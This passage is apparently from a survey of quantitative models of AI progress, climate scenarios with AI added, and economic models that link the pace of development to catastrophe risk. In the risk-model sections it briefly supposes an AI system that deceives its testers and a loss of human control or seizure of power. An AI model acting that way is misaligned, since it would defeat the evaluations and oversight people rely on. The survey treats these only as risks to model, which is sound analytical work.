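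The right success rate to use in a risk model depends on the danger. A hacker can try again after a failed attack, so a 50% success rate may be more than enough. An AI system that manages a power grid would need to be far more reliable than 80%.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, every other trend in the table could accelerate. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that the pace has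 doubled overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

Both numbers could be inaccurate. The index covers work that is easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

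The choice of unit is an even bigger problem than the uncertainty in the estimates. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers from the code figure that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. The pace of progress has risen by a factor of 1.9. A modeller who used the 12-fold productivity figure in an equation meant for the pace of progress would get a very different projection.

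METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with little effort, and a person who works faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

METR has also proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a unit that is harder to inflate. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only on smaller budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, so even the best stopped being cheaper than people after a gain of about 1%. The human costs are very uncertain, and one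 contest covers only a small part of AI research.

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold for automated research, a doubled pace of progress, already depends on which estimate is used. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold. The upper end of the interval is well above it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra judges Anthropic to have already crossed the threshold.

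### GATE, from investment to output and back

GATE is the closest thing AI has to the climate researchers' integrated assessment models. It joins AI development to the economy in one system of equations, starting with the price of compute. Let *H* be the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware can perform, and let *S* be the number of effective operations that each real one is worth, given current software. The price of one effective operation a year is

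*1 / (H × S)*

If hardware becomes twice as good and software three times as good, the price falls to a sixth.

Research improves both quantities, and the same law governs each. For software it is

*growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ*

Here *R* is spending on software research, θ is how productive research is in general, and λ is how much extra spending helps. If the exponent φ is positive, progress gets harder because researchers use up the easy ideas first. If φ is negative, progress gets easier because each discovery helps them make the next. Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 1 and λ is 0.5. Once software has become twice as efficient, the same budget produces only half the growth rate, and researchers need four times the budget to restore the original rate.

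A software improvement makes every existing chip more useful, while a hardware improvement helps only with chips bought afterwards. Epoch AI's model also includes physical limits on both kinds of efficiency, and costs that rise steeply when the world tries to build data centres too fast.

The stock of effective compute then goes to training new AI systems or to running them. The largest training run, *C*, grows by whatever amount *D* developers devote to training at each moment:

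*dC/dt = D*

Running a system for longer on a hard problem can partly replace training. If ι is how many times more compute a system can use while it runs, its capability is equivalent to a training run of

*C × ι^(1/m)*

with *m* somewhere between 1 and 2. In Epoch AI's example, *C* is 10^30 operations, ι is 100 and *m* is 2, so the system performs as if its training had used 10^31. A legal threshold that counts only training compute would miss this tenfold gain. The substitution has limits, though, and some tasks stay out of reach until someone trains a larger model.

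In the next step, capability determines which tasks in the economy AI can do, and the compute left for running it determines how many "digital workers" do them. Users can choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the workforce permanently. Human and digital labour combine with buildings, machines and, optionally, a fixed resource such as land to produce output. The economy consumes part of this output and invests the rest, including in more compute and research, which feed back into AI capability. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the whole economy, so growth may stay moderate until automation is nearly complete.

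An imaginary social planner sets the size of each investment to maximise the discounted value of everyone's consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows the future, as in three of the six climate models. One optional setting makes the planner uncertain about what compute will achieve, which tends to lower investment. Another makes the planner overlook some of the benefits of research and so invest too little.

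Epoch AI lists many simplifications in GATE. The model has no separate role for data, reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, assumes a fixed set of tasks, and leaves out productivity growth from anything other than AI. For a safety framework, the most serious limitation is probably that GATE has a single planner with no rivals, so it can't directly represent two states or companies that invest more than they would like because they fear losing a race.

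### The AI Futures Model and automated research

In GATE, AI speeds up AI research mainly by making the economy richer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds a more direct route, in which AI systems do the research. It predicts when AI will reach milestones including an "automated coder", which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

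Effective compute is training compute times software efficiency. The forecasters estimate how much of it an automated coder needs by choosing a time horizon that such a system would have and extending the current trend in time horizons to that point. As AI takes over more of the coding, researchers can run their experiments sooner, and software improves faster. Once coding is automatic, progress depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. AI's research taste also improves as effective compute grows.

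Whether the process runs away depends on two parameters. Let *m* (a different quantity from GATE's *m*) be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Let β measure how much harder further software progress becomes, much like φ in GATE. If training compute stays fixed and only taste improves, then

*growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)*

Suppose a doubling of software efficiency takes six months now. If *m* is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and without physical limits infinitely many would fit into less than four years. If *m* is 0.8 instead, each takes 15% longer, and the tenth needs about 21 months. A modest change in *m* can therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down, and nobody has measured *m* or β well. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 38% chance that taste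 alone is enough for an explosion, and a median of five years from automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland expects about two years, because he thinks the model leaves out reasons for a faster takeoff.

The date of the automated coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Ten more doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to about eight working years. They would take 3.6 years at 131 days each, 2.3 years if each were 10% quicker than the one before, and 5.7 years if each were 10% slower. These cases are hard to distinguish with existing data, since random errors in the latest measurements are much larger than 10%.

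METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) centres its criticism on this. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative, and changing the parameter for the difficulty of doublings can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. The author also grants that some complexity is necessary. Some assumptions that are explicit in the larger model may only be implicit in a model with 8 parameters.

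*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色 [Isshiki], 2026) gives the representative dates from the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki attributes the delay since *AI 2027* to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The AI Futures Project itself says its forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later largely because it now expected less speedup from AI before that point.

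METR's report on Anthropic then suggested a larger early speedup, and in November 2026 the project moved its dates earlier. Judging by Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the project now appears to consider an AI that can fully automate AI research more likely than not in 2027. Mowshowitz disagrees and puts the chance somewhat below 50%. These forecasts don't all use the same milestone, but the central date has moved by several years and back within a year and a half, which makes it a poor basis for a single scenario. It would be better to run the model at both ends of the range and check whether a policy works in each case.

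### Where harm would enter

Neither GATE nor the AI Futures Model estimates risk. GATE's outputs include economic growth, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated. If a faster path raised consumption by 1% and carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, GATE's planner would choose it, because the model counts the extra consumption but not the risk. The AI Futures Model produces dates for capabilities. The disasters in *AI 2027* are part of its written narrative, so no setting of the model's parameters can show whether people keep control. In climate scenarios, the model MAGICC converts emissions into warming, but AI scenarios have no equivalent model that converts capability into harm. A modeller could add a hazard rate, but would have to decide which capability it depends on.

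An average of many abilities may be the wrong measure of capability for a risk model. Marcus notes that Mythos was far better at coding than its predecessors but close to the trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. In a risk equation based on the index, Mythos would count as an ordinary step, even though AI systems need software skill to break into computers. The abilities of OpenAI's agents also vary widely within a single field. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs OpenAI's models. If dangerous abilities are just as uneven, each danger needs its own capability measure as well as its own limit.

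Capability gains are also hard to translate into risk because they can strengthen safeguards. An AI that finds software flaws helps attackers exploit them and helps defenders repair them first, and which effect is larger depends on who gets access and how quickly they act. Two pathways with identical compute, algorithms and time horizons could therefore carry very different risks. To distinguish them, a model would also need a driver for safety work. One possible starting point is OpenAI's count of documented workweeks on safety and alignment, which rose 77% between January and September 2026. The count provides a unit and some early data, but nobody knows how much risk a workweek removes.

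## Adding AI to the climate scenarios

Unlike the AI models, climate models already calculate a harmful outcome, so several research groups have added AI to the climate models and recalculated emissions and warming. These studies target the warming limit rather than AI safety, but a safety framework for AI would also have to fit a fast-changing technology into scenarios built for slow change.

### AI and the five societies

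*Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs. For example, if AI tutors greatly improved schooling in poor countries, women there would probably have fewer children, and the SSPs' population projections would be too high. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute, AI could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

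*How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* (Rylander, 2024) describes three directions that Carlsen thinks the field could take. Researchers could stop making long-term social scenarios because the uncertainty has grown too large. They could keep a database of influencing factors and combine them differently for each question. Or they could use AI to help build the scenarios. The database looks the most useful for testing a target, since a researcher could add AI as a factor without rewriting five stories. But results would be hard to compare if each modelling group built its own social scenarios.

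### Digital progress as a result of income

The SSP narratives barely mention digital technology. To fill this gap, Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025), projected it for each society up to 2050. They measured it with a United Nations index that combines telecoms infrastructure, education and online public services. Using data from 62 countries for 2003–2020, they fitted this equation:

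*digital level = country constant + b₁ × income per person + b₂ × population + b₃ × research spending*

The constant covers lasting differences between countries, such as trust and culture. An extra $10,000 of income per person adds about 0.10 to the index, which historically runs from 0 to 1. Putting each SSP's projections into the equation gives the highest digital level in SSP5 (fossil-fuelled growth) and the lowest in SSP3 (regional rivalry). The share of people in the 62 countries who live with relatively low digital levels in 2050 ranges from 5% in SSP5 to 45% in SSP3.

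The equation predicted the index for 2022 with an error below 3%, but a good forecast two years ahead is little evidence that it will be accurate for 2050. The equation doesn't include AI capability, so a country could have the same score whether its AI systems draft letters or run laboratories.

Fan and colleagues accept that a breakthrough in AI could disrupt their smooth trends, but they consider it a more fundamental limitation that digital technology also affects income. If AI doubled economic growth, the income figures in the equation would be wrong, and the method could not correct them.

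### Electricity for data centres

A second project uses the same index to estimate electricity use. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (2026), measured how electricity use in data centres changed when the digital level rose:

*change in ln(electricity) = β × change in ln(digital level) + regional term*

From 2010 to 2017, better equipment offset almost all the growth in demand, and β was about −0.5. From 2020 to 2024, demand grew much faster than efficiency, and β was about 7.5. Without the regional terms, a 10% rise in the digital level would cut electricity use by about 5% if β were −0.5 and double it if β were 7.5. Fan and colleagues treat the two periods as the limits of what could happen after 2030. Before 2030, they use International Energy Agency (IEA) projections, which include the expected growth of AI.

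In SSP2, the middle-of-the-road society, data centres use about 2,500 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2050, nine times as much as in 2020 and roughly 5% of the world's electricity. The range is 770 to 4,300 TWh. In North America and Europe, the choice between the two historical periods affects demand more than the choice of SSP does, while the reverse is true in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

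Existing models can miss this growth. Energy statistics count data centres as commercial buildings, and modellers usually project those buildings' demand from population, income and efficiency. One such model projects that North America's commercial buildings will use 987 TWh in 2050, but Fan and colleagues project about 1,200 TWh for the region's data centres alone.

They also test data centres against the warming limits. They give the sector 1% of the remaining carbon budget, about its present share of energy emissions. For a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C, that allows 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050. With the electricity mix of SSP2, using 2,500 TWh in 2050 would produce about 0.85 billion tonnes, a fifth of the 30-year allowance. Even the lowest demand path exceeds the 1.5°C allowance with that mix, but switching to renewable electricity from 2030 would keep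 data centres within it. The 1% share is deliberately strict. It raises the same question as dividing a risk budget between AI companies, because there is a reasonable case for giving more to a sector that grows while others shrink.

This work models AI only as demand for electricity, with its capability implicit in the demand figures. But electricity use need not grow in proportion to AI use. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added an AI computing sector to GCAM, one of the six models used for the SSPs, and found that US electricity demand did not rise linearly with AI services.

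### Asking experts for ranges

The 2026 preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* relies on expert judgement instead of past trends. The researchers consulted 17 people from universities, NGOs, technology companies and other organisations. They collected low, middle and high estimates (the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles) of how AI might change energy costs and demand, and put these into TIAM, an integrated assessment model. The table gives some of the 2040 values for their four scenarios.

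| Scenario | AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity in 2024 | Cost of renewables | Efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | Passenger travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Race | 27% | −40% | +55% | +81% |
| Climate-misaligned AI | 27% | −2% | +11% | +81% |
| Climate-aligned AI | 3% | −40% | +5% | −16% |
| AI Flop | 3% | −2% | +5% | No change |

Total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 range from 1.4% below to 11% above a baseline without AI. The possible increase is about eight times the possible reduction.

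The model doesn't represent AI capability. Experts estimated AI's effects directly, so each estimate depends on an unstated assumption about what AI will be able to do. This matters most in the climate-aligned scenario, which combines the largest fall in the cost of renewables with the smallest use of electricity. This combination is possible if small, specialised AI systems do most of the useful engineering. If that engineering needs the largest models, the scenario would need far more clean power than it assumes.

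The experts also expected much more electricity use than Fan and colleagues did. According to the supplement to *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, the experts' middle estimate for AI alone in 2040 is about 3,200 TWh, which is more than Fan and colleagues' central figure for all data centres in 2050. Their high estimate is about 8,300 TWh. The gap is probably because Fan and colleagues tie growth after 2030 to an index that rises slowly, while experts can imagine AI use growing independently of it.

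### A larger economy

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a small model that treats the world as one economy. In their version, investment builds up a stock of AI capital such as data centres. AI then speeds up productivity growth, automates tasks, reduces emissions in the rest of the economy and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. Before any climate policy, emissions are

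*(1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)*

Here *K* is ordinary capital, *K_AI* is AI capital, and σ and σ_AI are their respective emissions per dollar, which are higher for AI capital. Ω is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, for example to run a factory more efficiently.

Ye and colleagues choose two growth paths and set the equations to produce them, rather than modelling AI capability. One path is similar to the effect of earlier information technology, and the other to that of an industrial revolution. The table gives the results for 2100 if climate policy stays weak. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the avoided emissions are calculated from the other figures.

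| | No added AI | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Avoided by using AI | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total emissions | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

The figure of 40.4 billion tonnes for computing looks too high. At the carbon intensity that Fan and colleagues use for 2050, it would correspond to about 120,000 TWh, more than twice the world electricity demand they cite for that year. Part of the figure comes from building data centres, but that also uses energy. DICE has no separate energy sector, so data centre owners in the model can't buy more solar power when it is cheap. Emissions follow the amount of AI capital, with a rate of improvement fixed in advance. The 0.8°C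 is therefore less convincing than the finding that a richer world with weak climate policy emits more.

Without a strong climate policy, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains on the slower path and a quarter on the faster one. If the model has to keep warming below 2°C, those shares fall to about 11% and 3%, even though the costs now include cutting emissions. So the limit stays reachable on both paths, at least in a model where one planner controls all investment, as in GATE.

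### Why the studies disagree

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI could lower net emissions. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* gives the study's estimate for power, food and transport as 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes avoided each year by 2035, which would outweigh the extra emissions from the electricity that data centres use.

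Ye and colleagues assume emissions savings almost as large, about 3 billion tonnes in 2035, but they also count emissions from economic growth. On their slower path, growth explains most of the difference. Without growth, the 8.3 billion tonnes avoided in 2100 would offset most of the 9.9 billion added by computing. On the faster path, computing alone adds more emissions than AI avoids. To reverse the result, AI would have to cut emissions per unit of output by about 28% on the slower path and 90% on the faster one, at no extra cost.

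People's behaviour is another source of disagreement. If commuters can sleep in self-driving cars, some will move further from work. Another preprint, *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* (2026), puts the risks from digital applications in transport and buildings at five times those from data centres and other infrastructure, and concludes that near-term assessments of AI are too optimistic. This fits the expert scenarios, where passenger travel could rise by 81% or fall by 16%. A study that counts the fuel AI saves on each trip but not the extra trips will usually find that AI helps.

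*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) includes the delay before AI's benefits arrive. MIT Sloan (2026) explains that AI's emissions happen now, while the inventions that might reduce emissions are speculative and come later. The delay matters because later inventions don't undo the warming that earlier emissions caused.

| Work | How AI enters | How capability enters | Effect on emissions |
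|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, digital levels | Adoption of digital technology in general | Absent | Not calculated |
| Fan and colleagues, data centres | Electricity demand | Assumed, within demand | Only adds |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | Electricity, energy costs, travel and other demand | Assumed, within expert estimates | −1.4% to +11% in total by 2040 |
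| Ye and colleagues | Productivity, automation, computing, savings, adaptation | Assumed, through the growth path | +23% or +80% a year in 2100 |
| Stern and colleagues | Efficiency in three sectors, data-centre electricity | Assumed, through effective use | A net saving by 2035 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. With weak climate policy and faster growth, emissions seem more likely to rise than fall, but none of these studies can establish how likely the faster growth is.

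### Five years between two points

Climate scenarios usually run to 2100 because power plants last for decades and carbon dioxide stays in the air for much longer. The five societies also diverge slowly, so the decisive changes in AI may all happen before the societies look very different from one another.

Fan and colleagues project digital levels in five-year steps. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 16,000-fold from one point to the next. If it doubled every 196 days, it would grow about 640-fold. These trends may not last five years, but even two years at the faster rate would mean a 47-fold increase. A smooth line between the two points would not show when that increase happened, which a government that needs a year to set up inspections would want to know.

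Past relationships can also change within one step. An equation fitted to data-centre electricity use up to 2017 would have predicted flat or slightly falling demand, just before demand began to rise quickly. Fan and colleagues project the trends from both periods forward, which is sensible, but future demand could follow a third trend outside the limits these set.

The research cycle is slow too. O'Neill and colleagues published the SSP narratives in 2015, and Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that the next round of climate simulations still uses scenarios based on them. A ten-year cycle gives climate scientists time to run the same scenarios on many models. AI forecasters sometimes move their central dates by years within a few months, so an AI scenario could be out of date before a second team had finished modelling it.

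One solution would be to join two models. A fast one could simulate compute, algorithms and safeguards month by month for ten or fifteen years. Every five years it would pass electricity demand and productivity to a slower climate model, which could return energy prices and income. This would work for gradual change, but not for a catastrophe or a permanent seizure of power, after which the slower model's assumptions about markets and governments would no longer hold. Fan and colleagues, citing Carlsen's paper, suggest that a breakthrough to general AI might require a completely new scenario architecture.

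### Rivalry that slows AI and rivalry that speeds it up

Rivalry can slow AI down or speed it up, as the UK's Open Frontier and Take-Off scenarios illustrate. The SSPs include only rivalry that slows it down, in SSP3, which has the least digital progress and the lowest data-centre demand of the five. In SSP3 countries everywhere turn inward, but an AI race needs only two states rich enough to run one. Using SSP3 to represent an arms race would therefore assign the least AI to the scenario where it might be most dangerous.

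Modellers could keep the SSPs and add a separate driver for frontier AI that doesn't depend on average income. In SSP3, two countries could then invest heavily in data centres while most others fall behind. This would increase the number of scenarios, since combining five SSPs with three courses for AI gives fifteen, even before any policies are tested.

### Aiming at climate stability and AI safety together

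A January 2026 article in the journal *AI and Society* sketches four visions of governance for climate stability and AI safety. In a summary, the company OwnYourAI links humanity's ability to limit climate change to effective global governance. It also notes that a limited set of organisations develops the most influential AI tools and builds particular values into them. Such visions can describe what institutions should achieve, but someone would still have to test whether one policy can meet both the climate and AI safety targets.

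The same policy can sometimes help meet both targets. A treaty that capped training compute would reduce electricity demand and might give developers more time for safeguards. But it could also delay the cheaper renewables that the climate-aligned scenario depends on.

Success on climate could make AI safety harder. In Ye and colleagues' model, keeping warming below 2°C raises the best rate of AI investment on the faster path from 5.1% to 12.7% of output in 2100, because a less damaged economy earns more from AI. The model treats this as a gain because the only danger from AI it includes is emissions. If faster investment also raised the chance of losing control of AI systems, the best rate could be much lower. Abundant clean power could also make AI safety harder, because running data centres on solar panels helps to meet the warming limit without slowing the growth of compute.

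## Models that link the pace of development to the risk of catastrophe

None of the models described so far calculates the chance of an AI catastrophe. Several economists and AI researchers have written equations that link this chance to the pace of development. Their models are small, and in most of them one or two assumptions largely determine the result.

### Technology raises the risk, and wealth can lower it

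Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the yearly hazard rate as

*hazard rate = d × A^α × k^β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety, and *k* is the share of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest by paying for safety measures or banning profitable but risky methods. The constant *d* sets the overall scale of the hazard rate, α determines how steeply it rises with technology, and β determines how steeply it falls as people consume a smaller share. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard rate, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter.

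As technology advances, people can lower the hazard rate without consuming less only if β is larger than α. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, so that *k* halves. Doubling technology doubles the hazard rate and halving *k* divides it by four, so the rate falls to half its old level. If β were smaller than α, people could become safer only by growing poorer without end, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as a catastrophe of its own.

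Total risk stays below 100% only if the yearly rates add up to a finite sum, so the hazard rate must fall towards zero fast enough. Whether it does depends on how much people choose to sacrifice. In the model, a planner makes this choice by maximising everyone's discounted well-being, and the outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit.

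The condition for a finite sum follows in four steps:

1. If consumption *C* rises by 1%, well-being rises in proportion to *C*^(1−γ).
2. The hazard rate then rises by about β%, which costs β × hazard rate × *V*, where *V* is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.
3. The planner sacrifices consumption until the gain and the loss are equal, so *C*^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × *V*.
4. If γ is above 1, the ceiling on well-being makes *V* level off. The hazard rate must then fall in proportion to 1/*C*^(γ−1) as consumption grows.

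With steady growth and γ above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a fixed percentage a year, so its sum over time is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls only in proportion to 1/time, so the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Catastrophe is also certain if γ is below 1, because the rate levels off above zero.

The total hazard over all time can be finite and still be large. In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year. The rate rises for about 25 more years before it starts to fall, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 35%. Over the next twenty years the chance is about 2.4%, slightly above the earlier target of 2%. The planner gives up no consumption for safety during those twenty years, because people are not yet rich enough for the sacrifice to seem worthwhile. Giving up about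 9% of consumption throughout the period would meet the target, but the planner prefers to keep the consumption. If the hazard rate today were 1% a year, meeting the target would require giving up about 71% of consumption.

### When faster development is safer

In this model, faster growth lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes them richer sooner, and therefore willing to sacrifice more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, the yearly risk would immediately rise by about a fifth. But civilisation would skip ten risky years, and its chance of long-run survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A government with a twenty-year risk budget would consider the same jump a mistake, because the risk over those twenty years would rise from 2.4% to nearly 3%.

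The result assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools and policies improve only as time passes, regardless of the pace of technology. Speeding up technology can then turn a survivable path into certain catastrophe. This could easily be true of AI. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control very capable systems, and extra computing power does little to shorten that time, then building the systems in five years is more dangerous than building them in fifteen. An AI boom also differs from the balanced acceleration of all technology that the model describes.

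Another assumption is that danger comes from technology that already exists, such as a dangerous AI model that thieves could copy at any time. Danger can also come from developing something new, such as the first system that can deceive its testers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these state risk and transition risk. To include transition risk, they multiply the hazard rate by the pace of development raised to a power *z*. Without any safety policy, doubling the pace halves the time spent at each level of technology but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*z*. Total risk then falls if *z* is below 1, stays the same if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1.

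The table uses invented numbers to combine both kinds of risk. Existing technology adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year at any pace. New developments add 0.4% a year at the normal pace, and *z* is 2. The dangerous stage takes 50 years at the normal pace.

| Pace | Length of the dangerous stage | Yearly risk from existing technology | Yearly risk from new developments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
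| Quarter | 200 years | 0.1% | 0.025% | 22% |
| Half | 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Normal | 50 years | 0.1% | 0.4% | 22% |
| Double | 25 years | 0.1% | 1.6% | 35% |

In this scenario, half the normal pace is safest. No pace meets a 2% target, so a government would need better safeguards whatever pace it chose.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) focus on this trade-off in a revised version of their paper, and conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), they explain that the safest rate can be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of development, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against a permanent halt, but a much weaker one against pausing for a few years to finish a particular safeguard, because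 the state risk from those years may be small compared with the transition risk that the safeguard removes.

Safety policy widens the range of *z* in which speed helps. Once people have started to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any *z* below 5, with γ at 1.5 and β at 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this relies partly on safety measures that cover many developments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, rather than protective equipment that each laboratory must buy separately. They also point out that faster growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, so the paper does not support leaving risky technology unregulated.

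### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from a different question. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones asks how long a society should let it run. If δ is the yearly risk and *g* the growth rate, it should continue as long as

*value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < g / δ*

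An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, so the left side is now about 6. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Society should therefore start, then stop once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right side would be 5, so society should never start.

How soon the left side reaches 10 depends on γ. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. If γ is 2, it has to grow by only 57%, because rich people get little from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying.

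Jones also considers a single gamble, taken once when society adopts AI. The last three columns of the table show the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in that case. (For these columns, the first row uses a γ of 1.01.)

| γ | Years of AI growth at 1% risk a year | Total risk accepted over those years | One gamble for 10% growth | One gamble for infinite consumption | One gamble for 10% growth and half the death rate |
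|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption isn't worth much risk. Longer lives are worth far more, because the ceiling on well-being doesn't limit their value. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If society also gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption and halved death rates rises above 90%, even with γ at 3. Many people would probably take that as a reason to distrust the method. Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that people who see extinction as worse would accept less risk.

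These figures show how much risk is worth taking, but not whether a given safety target can be met. In Jones's first model, the yearly risk is fixed and the only choice is when to stop, so a 2% target can always be met by stopping after two years. The model doesn't include safety research, so it can't show whether such research would allow forty years of growth within the same 2%. It is more useful for choosing the target. For example, a society with a γ of 2 that considered a 4% risk acceptable could make 4% its limit and use another model to look for ways to stay within it.

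Jones notes that his earlier model leaves out investment in safety, and he adds it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even for people who place no value on future generations.

### Waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their example there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. A sector should switch once

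*extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck*

The right side shrinks as years pass without a disaster. The estimated probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore switch in order of danger, starting with the least dangerous.

In one model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities and being stuck with it becomes worse. The model compares a slower new technology that improves by 2.6% a year and a faster one that improves by 3.8% with an old technology that improves by 2%. With these numbers, the model's adoption rule implies that the safest sector should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. But full adoption takes almost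 60 years for the faster technology and about 40 for the slower one. Private firms would adopt sooner because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct this.

This can be consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that faster progress is usually safer, because the two papers are about different choices. Society can develop a technology quickly and still be slow to use it. A ban on using it would count as a sacrifice of consumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation.

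Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and the case for delay is weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it might justify early experiments in a few sectors. Delay can also have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended.

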